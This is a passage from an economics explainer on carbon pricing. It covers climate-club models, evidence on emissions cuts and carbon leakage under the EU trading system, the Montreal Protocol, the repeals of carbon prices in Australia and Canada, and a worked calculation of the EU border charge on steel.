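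This is a serious problem, because many estimates of the damage from a tonne are now well above $100. A club can charge less than the full damage, though. Nordhaus did not test a club with a price of $50 when a tonne does $200 of damage, but it should be easier to hold together than any $50 club in the table, because each country would want fairly deep cuts for its own sake.

### A club that faces retaliation

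Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, outsiders retaliate with whatever trade taxes serve them best. With the damage still at $156 a tonne, the highest carbon price at which every country would join depends on who starts the club.

| Founding members | Highest price that everyone accepts | Cut in world emissions |
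|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The largest of these cuts is about two-thirds of the 41% cut that the ideal carbon price would bring. With the European Union and the United States as founders, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they depend heavily on trade with the founders. Each new member makes it more expensive to stay out. China joins in the fifth round, and Australia and India join last, leaving no outsiders to penalise, so trade inside the club is free.

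The penalties are equivalent to a tariff of about 17% on a typical product, whereas Nordhaus went no higher than 10%. The harsher penalties and the higher damage estimate help explain why a club can survive at $89 in this model but struggles at $100 in Nordhaus's. The United States has no national carbon price, so the first row is probably the most relevant for now. Even in that row, the projected reduction is ten times that from the border taxes.

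Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, suggest building carbon prices into existing trade agreements. They find that the countries that benefit most from these agreements also generate more emissions through trade. The threat of losing access to foreign markets would therefore put the most pressure on the countries where it could reduce emissions most.

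### Who pays when rich countries charge at the border

Both kinds of policy can hurt poor exporters. Suppose a developing country sells steel to Europe at $600 a tonne, and Europe introduces a border charge of $100 a tonne. Buyers will not accept the whole increase, so the price in Europe might rise to $670, leaving the exporter with $570. The exporting country loses $30 a tonne and some of its sales, and European governments collect the $100. In *Embodied Carbon Tariffs*, Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford (2011) simulated such charges and found that they reduced leakage, but that their main effect on welfare was to shift the burden of rich countries' climate policy to the developing world.

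Europe could return the $100 to the exporting country's government. The steel would still cost $670 in Europe, so the charge would still protect against leakage. But refunding a climate club's penalty would remove the reason to join. Nordhaus would instead exempt the poorest countries until they reached a middle income. Exempting every developing country would defeat the club's purpose, since countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, produce about 60% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

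An exemption based on income would not help every country with a lot to lose. South Africa is a middle-income country that relies on coal, so it faces either expensive cuts or tariffs. It joined in only 45% of Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union. When a tonne of emissions did $25 of damage, South Africa's preferred carbon price was $9, while the European Union's was $38. But South Africa preferred a club with a price of $18 to no agreement, because other countries' cuts would benefit it.

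### Trade law and the risk of a trade war

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to charge one member's goods a higher tariff than another's. A border adjustment is easier to defend than a penalty tariff because it matches the carbon price that domestic producers pay. To reduce disputes, the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026) recommends simple rules, clear links to domestic climate policy and fair treatment of trading partners.

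Nordhaus accepts that a uniform tariff on countries outside the club would conflict with current law, and proposes "climate amendments" that would allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But an amendment to the WTO's main rule against discrimination takes effect only if every member accepts it. The countries that the tariff is meant to punish could therefore block the amendment.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest that a club might manage without the amendments, because the club in their model survives retaliation. Relying on this would be risky, since the threat works in their model only if outsiders believe it and give in. Böhringer and colleagues warn that coercion could instead lead to damaging trade conflicts. The simulation in which every government sets border taxes for its own benefit gives some idea of the damage. Consumption falls by 0.5% worldwide, 1.2% in Africa and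 3.9% in Saudi Arabia, with little effect on emissions. Nordhaus also thinks governments should link climate policy to trade only if the benefits are clear enough to justify the danger to open markets.

Shapiro (2020), in *The Environmental Bias of Trade Policy*, found that most countries already have lower trade barriers for goods that cause high carbon dioxide emissions than for cleaner goods. This difference amounts to a subsidy of several hundred billion dollars a year for those emissions. Governments could remove it by making tariffs on the two kinds of goods more equal, without penalizing countries that stay out of a climate club.

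### Which assumptions matter most

Nordhaus's results depend heavily on the cost of cutting emissions. When he varied this cost by a factor of three, participation changed considerably at prices of $50 and $100. It barely changed when he divided the damage differently among countries or made large changes to the tariff rate that would benefit members most. His cost figures come partly from a 2009 engineering study, and solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since then. A club formed today could therefore probably sustain a higher price than his simulations suggest.

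Farrokhi and Lashkaripour reached similar conclusions when they lowered the assumed damage to $92 a tonne, changed how easily buyers switch between countries' goods, or changed how strongly the supply of fuel responds to its price. These checks don't test the assumption, made in both club models, that each government does what it calculates is best for its country's welfare. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour infer from environmental taxes that the United States counts about $7 of damage to itself from each tonne, yet it does not charge even that much nationally. A government that passes up a policy in its own interest may also fail to respond to a tariff as the models predict.

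Leakage estimates have a different weakness. Chen and colleagues note that many models assume capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out cases such as a steel company keeping its old works running in Europe but building its next one in Asia. This decision adds little to leakage in its first year but can affect emissions for decades.

The club models also provide little information about how to start a club. Nordhaus's model covers a single period, and the rounds in which countries join Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club are steps in a calculation, not years. Real founders would have to impose tariffs and endure retaliation while most of the world was still outside the club, and a new government could leave before the last countries joined.

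## Statistical studies of carbon prices in operation

Governments have charged for carbon since 1990, when Finland introduced the first carbon tax, so researchers can compare the models' predictions with what firms did. Carbon prices have reduced emissions modestly in nearly every place where researchers have studied them well. In the early years they seem to have moved little production abroad, but European prices were low then and most factories got their permits for free.

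### How much emissions have fallen

A fall in emissions after a carbon price begins does not prove that the price worked. Europe's factories emitted much less in 2009, for example, mainly because the financial crisis had reduced demand for their products. Researchers therefore compare places or firms that pay for carbon with similar ones that do not.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. It found statistically significant cuts in emissions (cuts unlikely to be due to chance) for 17 of the 21 policies. These cuts ranged from 5% to 21% of what emissions would otherwise have been, and the average across all the policies was 10.4%.

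Some of this is probably exaggeration. Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions by 5%, but a small study can only detect cuts of 8% or more. If journals publish only the studies that detect a cut, every small study in print will overstate the effect. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the roughly 30% of estimates with enough data behind them, the average fell to 6.8% and the range to 4–15%. Since carbon prices cover about 29% of world emissions, an average effect of this size would lower world emissions by about 2%.

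The size of the cut is only weakly related to the price, at least across different places. The table gives average prices in 2010 dollars and the measured cuts before the correction.

| Policy | Average price per tonne | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in the northeastern United States | $3 | 21% |
| China's regional pilot systems | Under $8 | 13% |
| European Union | $20 | 7% |
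| British Columbia | $18 | 5% |

The American system started just as the shale boom made natural gas cheap, which gave power stations another reason to burn less coal. In China, many cuts were cheap, and firms may have taken even a low price as a sign that the government was serious. The table therefore doesn't imply that raising the price in one country would achieve nothing. Studies of fuel prices find that a 1% rise eventually reduces fuel use by 0.31–0.85%. A carbon price of $100 a tonne, which adds around 15% to the price of petrol, should therefore eventually reduce petrol use by roughly 5–13%.

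In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) first searched the records of 41 countries for sudden large falls in emissions between 1998 and 2022, then checked which of 1,500 climate policies had begun at about the same time. They found 63 successes, which together cut emissions by 0.6–1.8 billion tonnes.

Policies usually worked better in combination. In Britain's power sector, a minimum carbon price coincided with subsidies for renewable energy and a plan to close coal-fired stations. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 2% in 2019. Some successes did not involve a carbon price. PIK's *What Works* cites American transport, where tax incentives for cleaner vehicles accompanied efficiency standards. The OECD (2025) reports that carbon pricing has not consistently cut emissions from electricity in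 developing countries, partly because prices were too low.

This method cannot separate the effects of policies that start together. It also tends to miss a carbon price that lowers emissions by 1% a year, because emissions don't fall suddenly. It provides better evidence about what large, fast cuts require than about whether carbon prices work.

### Matching firms on either side of a threshold

The EU's trading system allows a good comparison because it leaves out small installations. A plant that burns fuel must take part if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts. Two firms with the same total capacity of 30 megawatts can therefore face different rules. A firm with plants of 25 and 5 megawatts needs permits for the larger one, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants needs none.

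Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* to study French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. Of the 4,201 firms in their data, 252 were in the trading system. The typical regulated firm emitted about 40 times as much as the typical unregulated one, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead paired each regulated firm with the most similar unregulated firm in the same industry, based on emissions, output, jobs, capital, imports and energy use in 2000, before firms knew much about the coming system. This left 149 regulated firms with usable matches.

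For each pair, the researchers calculated

effect = (change at the regulated firm since 2000) − (change at its partner since 2000).

Suppose a regulated glassworks cuts its emissions by 25% and its unregulated partner cuts by 10%. The partner's cut is an estimate of what the glassworks would have done anyway, so the estimated effect of the trading system is the other 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both firms equally, such as a recession or a change in gas prices. The estimate is right only if both firms' emissions would have changed by the same percentage without the trading system. Between 1996 and 2004, before trading began, the average emissions of regulated firms and their partners did stay within about 3% of each other.

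The table gives the average effects. The ranges in brackets come from the study's standard errors and show how far chance alone could have moved each estimate.

| Measure | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −14% (−25 to −3) | −16% (−31 to −2) |
| Value added (sales minus bought materials) | −5% (−22 to +12) | +10% (−6 to +25) |
| Jobs | 0% (−7 to +7) | +5% (−5 to +14) |
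| Machinery and buildings | +8% (−1 to +17) | +11% (−1 to +22) |

The regulated firms appear to have cut emissions by buying better equipment. Their investment in cleaner production machinery, such as efficient boilers, roughly doubled compared with their partners'. In interviews, French managers also described recovering waste heat and adjusting their industrial processes to save energy. The regulated firms did not cut emissions by switching to gas or buying more electricity, and their imports did not rise detectably.

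The evidence for lower emissions is stronger than the evidence that the firms lost nothing. Colmer and colleagues detected no economic damage, but their data for the first period are compatible with a fall in value added of about a fifth. Even after matching, the typical regulated firm emitted about two and a half times as much as the firm it was paired with. When the researchers required very close matches, they lost almost half of the sample, and none of the effects was statistically significant.

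Competition between the paired firms could also distort the results. Suppose the regulated glassworks loses 5% of its sales to its partner, whose sales rise by 5%. The method would report a 10% loss of sales, twice the real one, and some of the emissions it counted as cut would have moved to the partner. The unregulated firm might also take the chance to raise its prices, as Marchioro points out in *Carbon Permits Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, and it would then no longer show what would have happened without the policy. *Estimating the effects of regulation when treated and control firms compete* allows for this competition and still finds that the EU system reduced emissions at regulated plants without reducing their firms' revenues.

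A French firm's cuts may not lower total EU emissions, because each tonne it cuts frees a permit that a Polish power station could use. The French cuts probably did lower the total in 2005–2007, because the EU had issued too many permits and the unused ones expired. From 2008 firms could save spare permits for later years, so some of the cuts may only have postponed emissions.

Results from other countries are mixed. Colmer and colleagues cite a fall in regulated firms' emissions in Norway but no detectable fall in Germany. A study of four countries, including France and Britain, found that emissions fell by about 10%. The French figures are therefore probably towards the high end for European manufacturing.

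### Whether production moved abroad

Multinational companies should find it easiest to avoid a carbon price, because they already have factories elsewhere. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, followed 1,122 of them from 2007 to 2014, including 261 in the EU's emissions trading system. The companies reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such data for investors. If a company were moving polluting production abroad, Europe's share of its emissions would fall.

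Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no sign that regulated companies had shifted emissions outside Europe, even among those the European Commission considered especially at risk of doing so, and could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they installed the same cleaner equipment everywhere.

That ceiling equals the average prediction from the older trade models, so the result does not refute them. The result also covers only leakage inside a company, so it excludes customers lost to foreign rivals and leakage through the fuel market.

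Trade statistics can show whether firms have lost customers to foreign competitors. In a 2019 study summarised by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Naegele and Zaklan found no increase in Europe's net imports due to the EU system, whether measured by value or by the carbon emitted in making the goods.

Aichele and Felbermayr reached the opposite conclusion about the Kyoto Protocol. Exports from countries with emissions targets under the treaty fell by 14%, and the carbon in their imports from countries without targets rose by 8%. The effects were strongest in industries such as metals, cement and paper. But China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many of these countries ratified the treaty, and its exports would have grown rapidly anyway. A Kyoto target also isn't a carbon price, and governments could pursue it in many ways. The study shows that trade shifted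 in the direction expected from leakage, but it is weaker evidence of how much trade a carbon price shifts.

Leakage may also happen further down the supply chain. A French carmaker may pay little for its own emissions, but its European suppliers of steel and glass do pay for theirs, and may raise their prices. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied French manufacturers that rely on such materials, comparing their imports of products that the trading system covers with their imports of other products from the same non-member countries. Very few of these manufacturers were in the system themselves.

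By 2019 the average manufacturer bought 34% of its imports of covered products from outside the system, compared with an estimated 29.7% if the system had had no effect. The shift became significant from 2013, which may explain why Naegele and Zaklan, whose data ended in 2011, did not find it. Colmer and colleagues would have missed it because they looked at firms inside the system.

Permits mostly cost less than €10 between 2013 and 2017, which fits this explanation a little awkwardly. Coster and colleagues suggest that firms were preparing for higher prices. Chinese steelmakers were also exporting large surpluses in those years, and a comparison with unregulated Chinese goods would not remove that effect. When the researchers allowed for changes in each buying industry, the estimated shift halved. Some of it is probably leakage, but the number of tonnes leaked cannot be calculated from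 a change in import shares.

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, looked for leakage in Africa, which companies' own reports cover poorly. They located almost 16,000 subsidiaries of multinational companies there and used maps of estimated emissions to track pollution around each site from 2010 to 2019. When a company's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies, emissions around its African sites rose by more than 2%. The companies also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment hardly changed.

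A neighbour's factory can raise the emissions mapped at a company's site, so this measure is rougher than the company's own accounts. But it includes companies that disclose nothing, which may be the ones with the most to hide. A 2% rise at African sites could still be small in tonnes compared with the cuts in Europe.

Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies that measured leakage from trading systems around the world. A positive figure means trade, emissions or power generation increased outside the priced area.

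| Where leakage might appear | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | +3% | −3 to +9 |
| Emissions at other sites of the same firm | +4% | −2 to +10 |
| Coal power in neighbouring US states | +5% | 0 to +9 |
| Other power, mainly gas, in neighbouring US states | +39% | −5 to +83 |

The trade models predicted leakage in electricity too, but leakage doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. If a coal-fired plant in a state with a carbon price emits 1 tonne per unit of electricity, and a gas-fired plant across the border replaces it and emits 0.4 tonnes, the leakage rate is 40%, but total emissions still fall by 0.6 tonnes per unit. Because of leakage, the 21% cut in the northeastern states overstates the cut for the country as a whole.

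Chen and colleagues also found a significant increase in investment outside the priced areas. This is their most worrying result, because many trade models leave out this slow kind of leakage. In Germany, the average effect on foreign investment was close to zero, though with a wide margin of error. *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* found that a small number of firms expanded abroad, mainly those with little heavy equipment to leave behind. These firms were not large emitters, so probably little carbon moved with them.

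### Pollution havens

A pollution haven is a place that attracts dirty industry because its environmental rules are weak. Economists began looking for these havens long before carbon prices existed. The evidence suggests that strict rules push some production away, but usually affect firms' choice of location less than other factors do.

Energy prices are a useful way to test the effects of carbon prices, because a carbon price affects a factory mainly by making its energy more expensive. According to the studies that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues review, a 10% rise in a country's energy prices relative to its rivals' increases net imports by about 1–8%, and the effect is significant only in energy-intensive industries. Energy is a small part of most manufacturers' total costs, and moving would mean abandoning equipment, trained workers and nearby customers.

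Companies may respond more to a country's environmental rules as a whole than to its energy prices. Ben-David and colleagues found that firms headquartered in countries with stricter environmental laws emitted less at home and more abroad. These firms might differ in other ways, since strict laws are more common in rich countries whose companies have been moving factories overseas for many reasons.

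The clearest examples of production moving away from regulation come from China, where a firm can move it without leaving the country. Känzig and colleagues describe how large manufacturers, when the government ordered them to save energy, cut output and shifted some of it to unregulated firms in the same business group instead of becoming more efficient. Firms in China's pilot carbon markets also moved emissions to sister firms outside those markets and put new investment in other regions, although a permit cost only about $5.

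Chen and colleagues suspect that leakage is worse when a carbon price covers only one region, because moving within a country is easier than crossing a border. This would make the pilots a poor guide to China's national system, which leaves firms fewer places to move to. But regional prices do not always cause leakage. Firms in the emissions trading systems of Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at their sites elsewhere in Japan.

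### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive. His hypothesis has a weak version, that regulation encourages firms to innovate, and a strong version, that the innovations save more than the regulation costs. If the strong version were generally true, countries would have little reason to free ride, because a carbon price would pay for itself.

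There is fairly good evidence for the weak version. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared similar firms inside and outside the EU system and estimated that it had increased low-carbon patents at regulated firms by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. These firms are a small part of the economy, so total European patenting of low-carbon technology rose by only about 1%. The French firms' purchases of better machinery also support the weak version, though these firms were adopting technology rather than inventing it.

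Anyone who holds the strong version has to explain why firms would ignore profitable improvements until a government forced them to act. Colmer and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require firms to be careless. In an invented example, an efficient boiler costs a factory €85,000 a year, including interest, and saves €80,000 of fuel, so the factory sensibly does not buy it. The boiler would also avoid 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At a permit price of €20 a tonne, that saves another €10,000 and makes the boiler worth buying.

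With the boiler, the factory needs less fuel to make each tonne of its product. It may therefore produce and sell more, and its measured productivity may rise. But the boiler still costs €5,000 a year more than it saves in fuel. A statistician who saw only the factory's output, jobs and fuel use might conclude that the carbon price had made it more competitive, when the price had imposed a small cost on it.

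Nobody has shown that carbon prices usually make firms more profitable, and the measurements of productivity are inconclusive. Colmer and colleagues estimate that the EU system raised productivity by about 5% in 2008–2012, but their range extends from a 6% loss to a 15% gain. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) found that stricter American air-quality rules lowered the productivity of polluting factories by about 2.6%. That result is not a fair test of a carbon price, because the rules often required plants to install particular equipment. Porter had argued for rules that leave firms free to find their own methods, as a carbon price does.

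### What low prices and free permits may have hidden

Most of the reassuring European evidence comes from years when permits cost less than €30 and manufacturers received most of theirs free. Free permits can make a carbon price profitable for a manufacturer. Suppose the new boiler cut the works' emissions from 5,000 tonnes a year to 4,500. The table shows the change in its yearly profit, compared with having no carbon price and no new boiler, if it cannot raise its prices.

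| Permit price | With 5,000 free permits | With no free permits |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | +€5,000 | −€95,000 |
| €80 | +€35,000 | −€365,000 |

With free permits, the works sells the 500 it no longer needs and has no reason to leave. Suppose moving abroad would cost it the equivalent of €150,000 a year. It would stay even if it had to buy every permit at €20, but it would leave if permits cost €80. Researchers who studied it at €20 would correctly measure no leakage, but they would be wrong to predict none at €80.

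The doubt is much less serious when it comes to whether prices cut emissions, because even a plant with free permits gains more by cutting emissions when the price is higher. European power stations have had to buy most of their permits since 2013, and they have cut emissions faster than manufacturers have. But they face little competition from outside Europe, so their experience is almost no guide to whether a steelworks would survive if it had to buy most of its permits.

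Research on higher prices is only beginning. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found fewer than ten studies of policies with an average price above $30, and PIK's *Carbon pricing works* notes that their analysis does not yet include the recent steep rise in prices. *Emission Trading and Overlapping Environmental Support* (Mulier, Ovaere and Stimpfle, 2024) examines an unexpected tightening of the EU system and finds that the installations most exposed to the carbon price cut their emissions sharply. This supports the expectation that firms respond when the system becomes stricter.

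The Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) reports that recent changes in EU carbon pricing measurably harmed the financial performance of regulated firms, though it describes the harm as manageable. The earlier studies mostly found no harm. A fall in financial performance is the kind of pressure that would eventually lead firms to close factories, but it does not show that any have closed.

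The years of high carbon prices are also hard to study. Permit prices rose from about €25 in 2019 to more than €80 in 2022, just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas far more expensive in Europe than in America or Asia. Many European chemical and metal works cut production. Comparing regulated and unregulated firms in the same country can remove some of the effect of gas prices, but regulated firms usually burn more gas, so they suffered more from the rise in gas prices as well as the rise in permit prices.

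European governments are replacing free permits with a border charge, which may already be affecting trade. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade*, a 2026 study, found that India's high-emission steelmakers reduced their exports to the EU while importers had to report emissions but did not yet have to pay. Low-emission steelmakers kept their exports steady. If this continues, European steelmakers will face less competition at home from the dirtiest foreign producers.

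In a simulation that Coster and colleagues fitted to French firms, a carbon price of €100 reduced the emissions from making French manufacturers' inputs by only 0.4% alone, but by 3.1% with a matching charge on imports. If the simulation is right, the import charge matters a great deal at high carbon prices. Researchers can't yet test such predictions on industries that pay the carbon price in full, which European cement makers won't do until 2034. A company deciding today where to build a plant has to guess what permits will cost by then.

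## Case histories: ozone, repealed carbon taxes and border charges

A company that tries to predict carbon prices mostly has to predict political decisions. Governments have kept some environmental rules for decades, even though rivals could gain by ignoring them, and have dropped others within two or three years. Foreign competition explains only some of these outcomes.

### How the ozone treaty changed the sums

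Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled most refrigerators, drove aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich members to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Later amendments required rich countries to phase them out fully by 1996 and poor countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and use of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

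The United States had a selfish reason to cut almost all its CFC emissions, even though a kilogram of CFCs does the same harm wherever it escapes, which gives countries an incentive to free ride. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and spare it about $3.6 trillion of harm, mostly deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have spared it about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times their cost. A country acting alone on carbon dioxide has a selfish reason to make only small cuts.

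Substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs low. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls for years, but CFCs were a small part of its business and it was well placed to sell the replacements. American companies had also been subject to a national ban on most CFC sprays since 1978, while European firms faced weaker rules. The American companies wanted any further restrictions to apply to their rivals too, which gave them a competitive reason to support a treaty.

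Poorer countries had less to gain, and many were just starting to make refrigerators. The treaty gave them two incentives to join. Members had to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund also paid poor members the extra cost of switching. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a middle-income country $20 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm to its own people. If it stayed outside the treaty and members stopped buying its refrigerators, it would lose $60 million. The table uses these invented figures and leaves out what the country gains from other countries' cuts.

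| What the treaty includes | Country joins | Country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No trade ban and no fund | −$15 million | $0 |
| Trade ban only | −$15 million | −$60 million |
| Fund only | +$5 million | $0 |
| Trade ban and fund | +$5 million | −$60 million |

Either measure would bring this country in, but the ban alone would force it to join and leave it poorer. China and India refused to join until the rich countries agreed to the fund. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, also joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules to keep its trade.

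The trade ban was believable partly because the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. An outsider would therefore lose most of its market from the start. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did best under a similar rule. The ban also prevented leakage, since a CFC factory that moved to a country outside the treaty would have lost its customers in member countries.

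Individual firms could still profit by cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were secretly using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Competition had pushed these firms to break the ban, but the Chinese government had the power to enforce it, and after a crackdown emissions fell again within about two years.

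### What carbon lacks

Cutting carbon dioxide has none of these advantages to the same degree. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and their customers could switch without changing how they lived. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Some large economies might gain from acting alone if the highest damage estimates are right, but their ratio of benefits to costs would be far below 65 to 1.

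The trade ban is hard to copy for carbon dioxide. It covered a short list of chemicals and products, but making nearly anything that countries trade emits some carbon dioxide, so an equivalent ban would stop most trade. The ozone negotiators also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They gave up because customs officers could not identify these goods. A border charge on carbon requires the same kind of information about how every tonne of steel was made.

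A similar fund for climate would have to be far larger than the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, to which donors promised $965 million for 2024 to 2026. At the UN climate talks in 2024, rich countries agreed to lead an effort to raise $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. That is almost a thousand times the Multilateral Fund's yearly amount, and many recipients called the target inadequate.

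The ozone treaty now also serves as a climate treaty. Many replacements for CFCs are hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap heat strongly. In 2016 members agreed to phase them down, which should avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved this amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, an unusually wide margin for a climate measure. American manufacturers supported it because they already made the next generation of coolants and wanted to sell them abroad.

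### Australia's repeal in 2014

Before the 2010 election, Australia's prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised not to introduce a carbon tax. Her Labor Party then lost its majority and needed the support of the Greens, and in July 2012 the government began charging about 350 large emitters A$23 a tonne. The price was due to float after three years as part of a trading system. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, called the scheme a tax and a broken promise. He won the election of September 2013, and his government repealed the scheme in July 2014.

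Foreign competition was a large part of the argument. European permits cost only about €5 in 2013, so Australian firms could fairly complain that they faced a much higher price. But the government gave free permits to industries that competed with imports. In the most exposed industries, these covered 94.5% of the average emissions for each product. An average producer therefore had to buy permits for 5.5% of its emissions, which cost it A$1.27 per tonne of its total emissions.

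The price gap might also have disappeared without a repeal. In July 2013 Labor offered to end the fixed price a year early and link the system to Europe's, which would have lowered the price to about A$6. This should have satisfied many critics if competition had been the main problem, but Abbott continued to campaign for repeal and won the election.

Household costs seem to be only part of the explanation, because the Treasury expected the scheme to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and gave it A$10.10 in tax cuts and benefits. But this compensation was easier to overlook than the cost, which appeared on every electricity bill. Bills had already risen sharply for several years, mostly because companies were spending more on poles and wires, and the carbon price added roughly another tenth.

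Abbott's former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, later said that the policy had never really been a carbon tax and that the opposition had made it a fight about household budgets, which she called "brutal retail politics". Party politics, focused on electricity bills, was probably the main cause of the repeal. Industry also contributed, as mining companies campaigned against the carbon price and a party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer provided the final votes in the Senate.

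The economists Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated that the carbon price cut emissions from electricity generation by 11–17 million tonnes over the two years it lasted. In 2023, with Labor back in power, Australia began lowering emissions limits each year for about 200 large industrial sites and allowed them to trade credits. Industry, the part of the economy most exposed to foreign competition, therefore faces a carbon price again, while households face no visible charge.

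### Canada drops the charge on drivers

Canada had two federal carbon prices from 2019. Households and small businesses paid a fuel charge, which reached C$80 a tonne in April 2024 and added about 18 cents to a litre of petrol. Large factories paid only for emissions above a standard for their industry. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, set the fuel charge to zero from 1 April and kept the industrial price. British Columbia, which had taxed carbon since 2008, ended its own consumer tax on the same day.

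This is close to the opposite of what a race to the bottom would produce. A steelworks in Ontario can lose business to one in Ohio, whereas drivers face no such competition, so a government that feared foreign competition above all would have helped the steelworks first. The industrial price was also expected to cut emissions more. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research organisation, attributed 20–48% of the country's expected emissions cuts by 2030 to it, compared with 8–14% for the fuel charge.

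Household budgets do not fully explain the decision either. The government returned about 90% of the money to households. A family of four in Ontario that burned 3,000 litres of petrol and 2,200 cubic metres of natural gas in a year would have paid about C$860 directly and received C$1,120. Prices of food and other goods also rose slightly, but most families still got back about as much as they paid, or more. Many did not realise this. Matto Mildenberger and other political scientists found in 2022 that Canadians often underestimated their rebates and that the payments had done little to increase support for the policy.

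The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned to "axe the tax" during the worst inflation in decades. The governing Liberals weakened their case in 2023 by exempting heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces, where they held many seats. Carney called the charge too divisive, removed it and won the election four weeks later. American tariff threats dominated that election, so nobody can say how much the removal contributed to his win.

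The carbon price on drivers ended for domestic reasons, but foreign competition did stall the industrial price. Alberta, which runs its own industrial pricing system, froze its price at C$95 in May 2025, citing the need to compete with the United States. In November it agreed with Carney's government to raise the price to C$130 over time.

### What an importer owes on a tonne of steel

The European Union's border charge, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers only had to report emissions from October 2023, and payment obligations began with goods imported in 2026. They will start buying certificates for those goods in February 2027. The bill for one tonne of a product is

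bill = p × (E − s × F) − c.

Here p is the certificate price, which follows the price of permits in the EU's own trading system, and E is the carbon dioxide emitted in making the tonne. F is the benchmark the EU uses to give out free permits, and s is the share of those permits that EU producers still receive. Finally, c is any carbon price already paid abroad, which is deducted from the charge.

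Carew (2026), in *CBAM Certificate Index ends second quarter at €75.28 per tCO2e*, gives a certificate price of €75.36 for imports in the first three months of 2026. Suppose a foreign steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 European steelmakers still receive 97.5% of their free permits, so the importer may deduct 97.5% of the benchmark, or 1.365 tonnes. The importer pays €48 for the remaining 0.635 tonnes. If the steelworks had already paid €5 of carbon tax at home on that tonne of steel, the bill would be €43.

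The table shows how the bill grows as current law phases out free permits, assuming a constant certificate price. A second steelworks emits only 1.7 tonnes for each tonne of steel.

| Year | Free permits remaining | Bill for steel at 2 tonnes | Bill for steel at 1.7 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €48 | €25 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €96 | €74 |
| 2034 | 0% | €151 | €128 |

The cleaner works has an advantage of about €23 in every year, because both importers deduct the same number of free permits. A small exporter may not benefit, because verifying a works' emissions is expensive and the importer uses a default figure if nobody has verified them. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, calculates that default figures may be cheaper for a Chinese firm that sends Europe less than 550 tonnes of flat steel in 2026. The EU also exempts importers that buy less than 50 tonnes of covered goods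 a year, which spares about nine-tenths of importers but still covers around 99% of the emissions.

### Keeping the price and softening it

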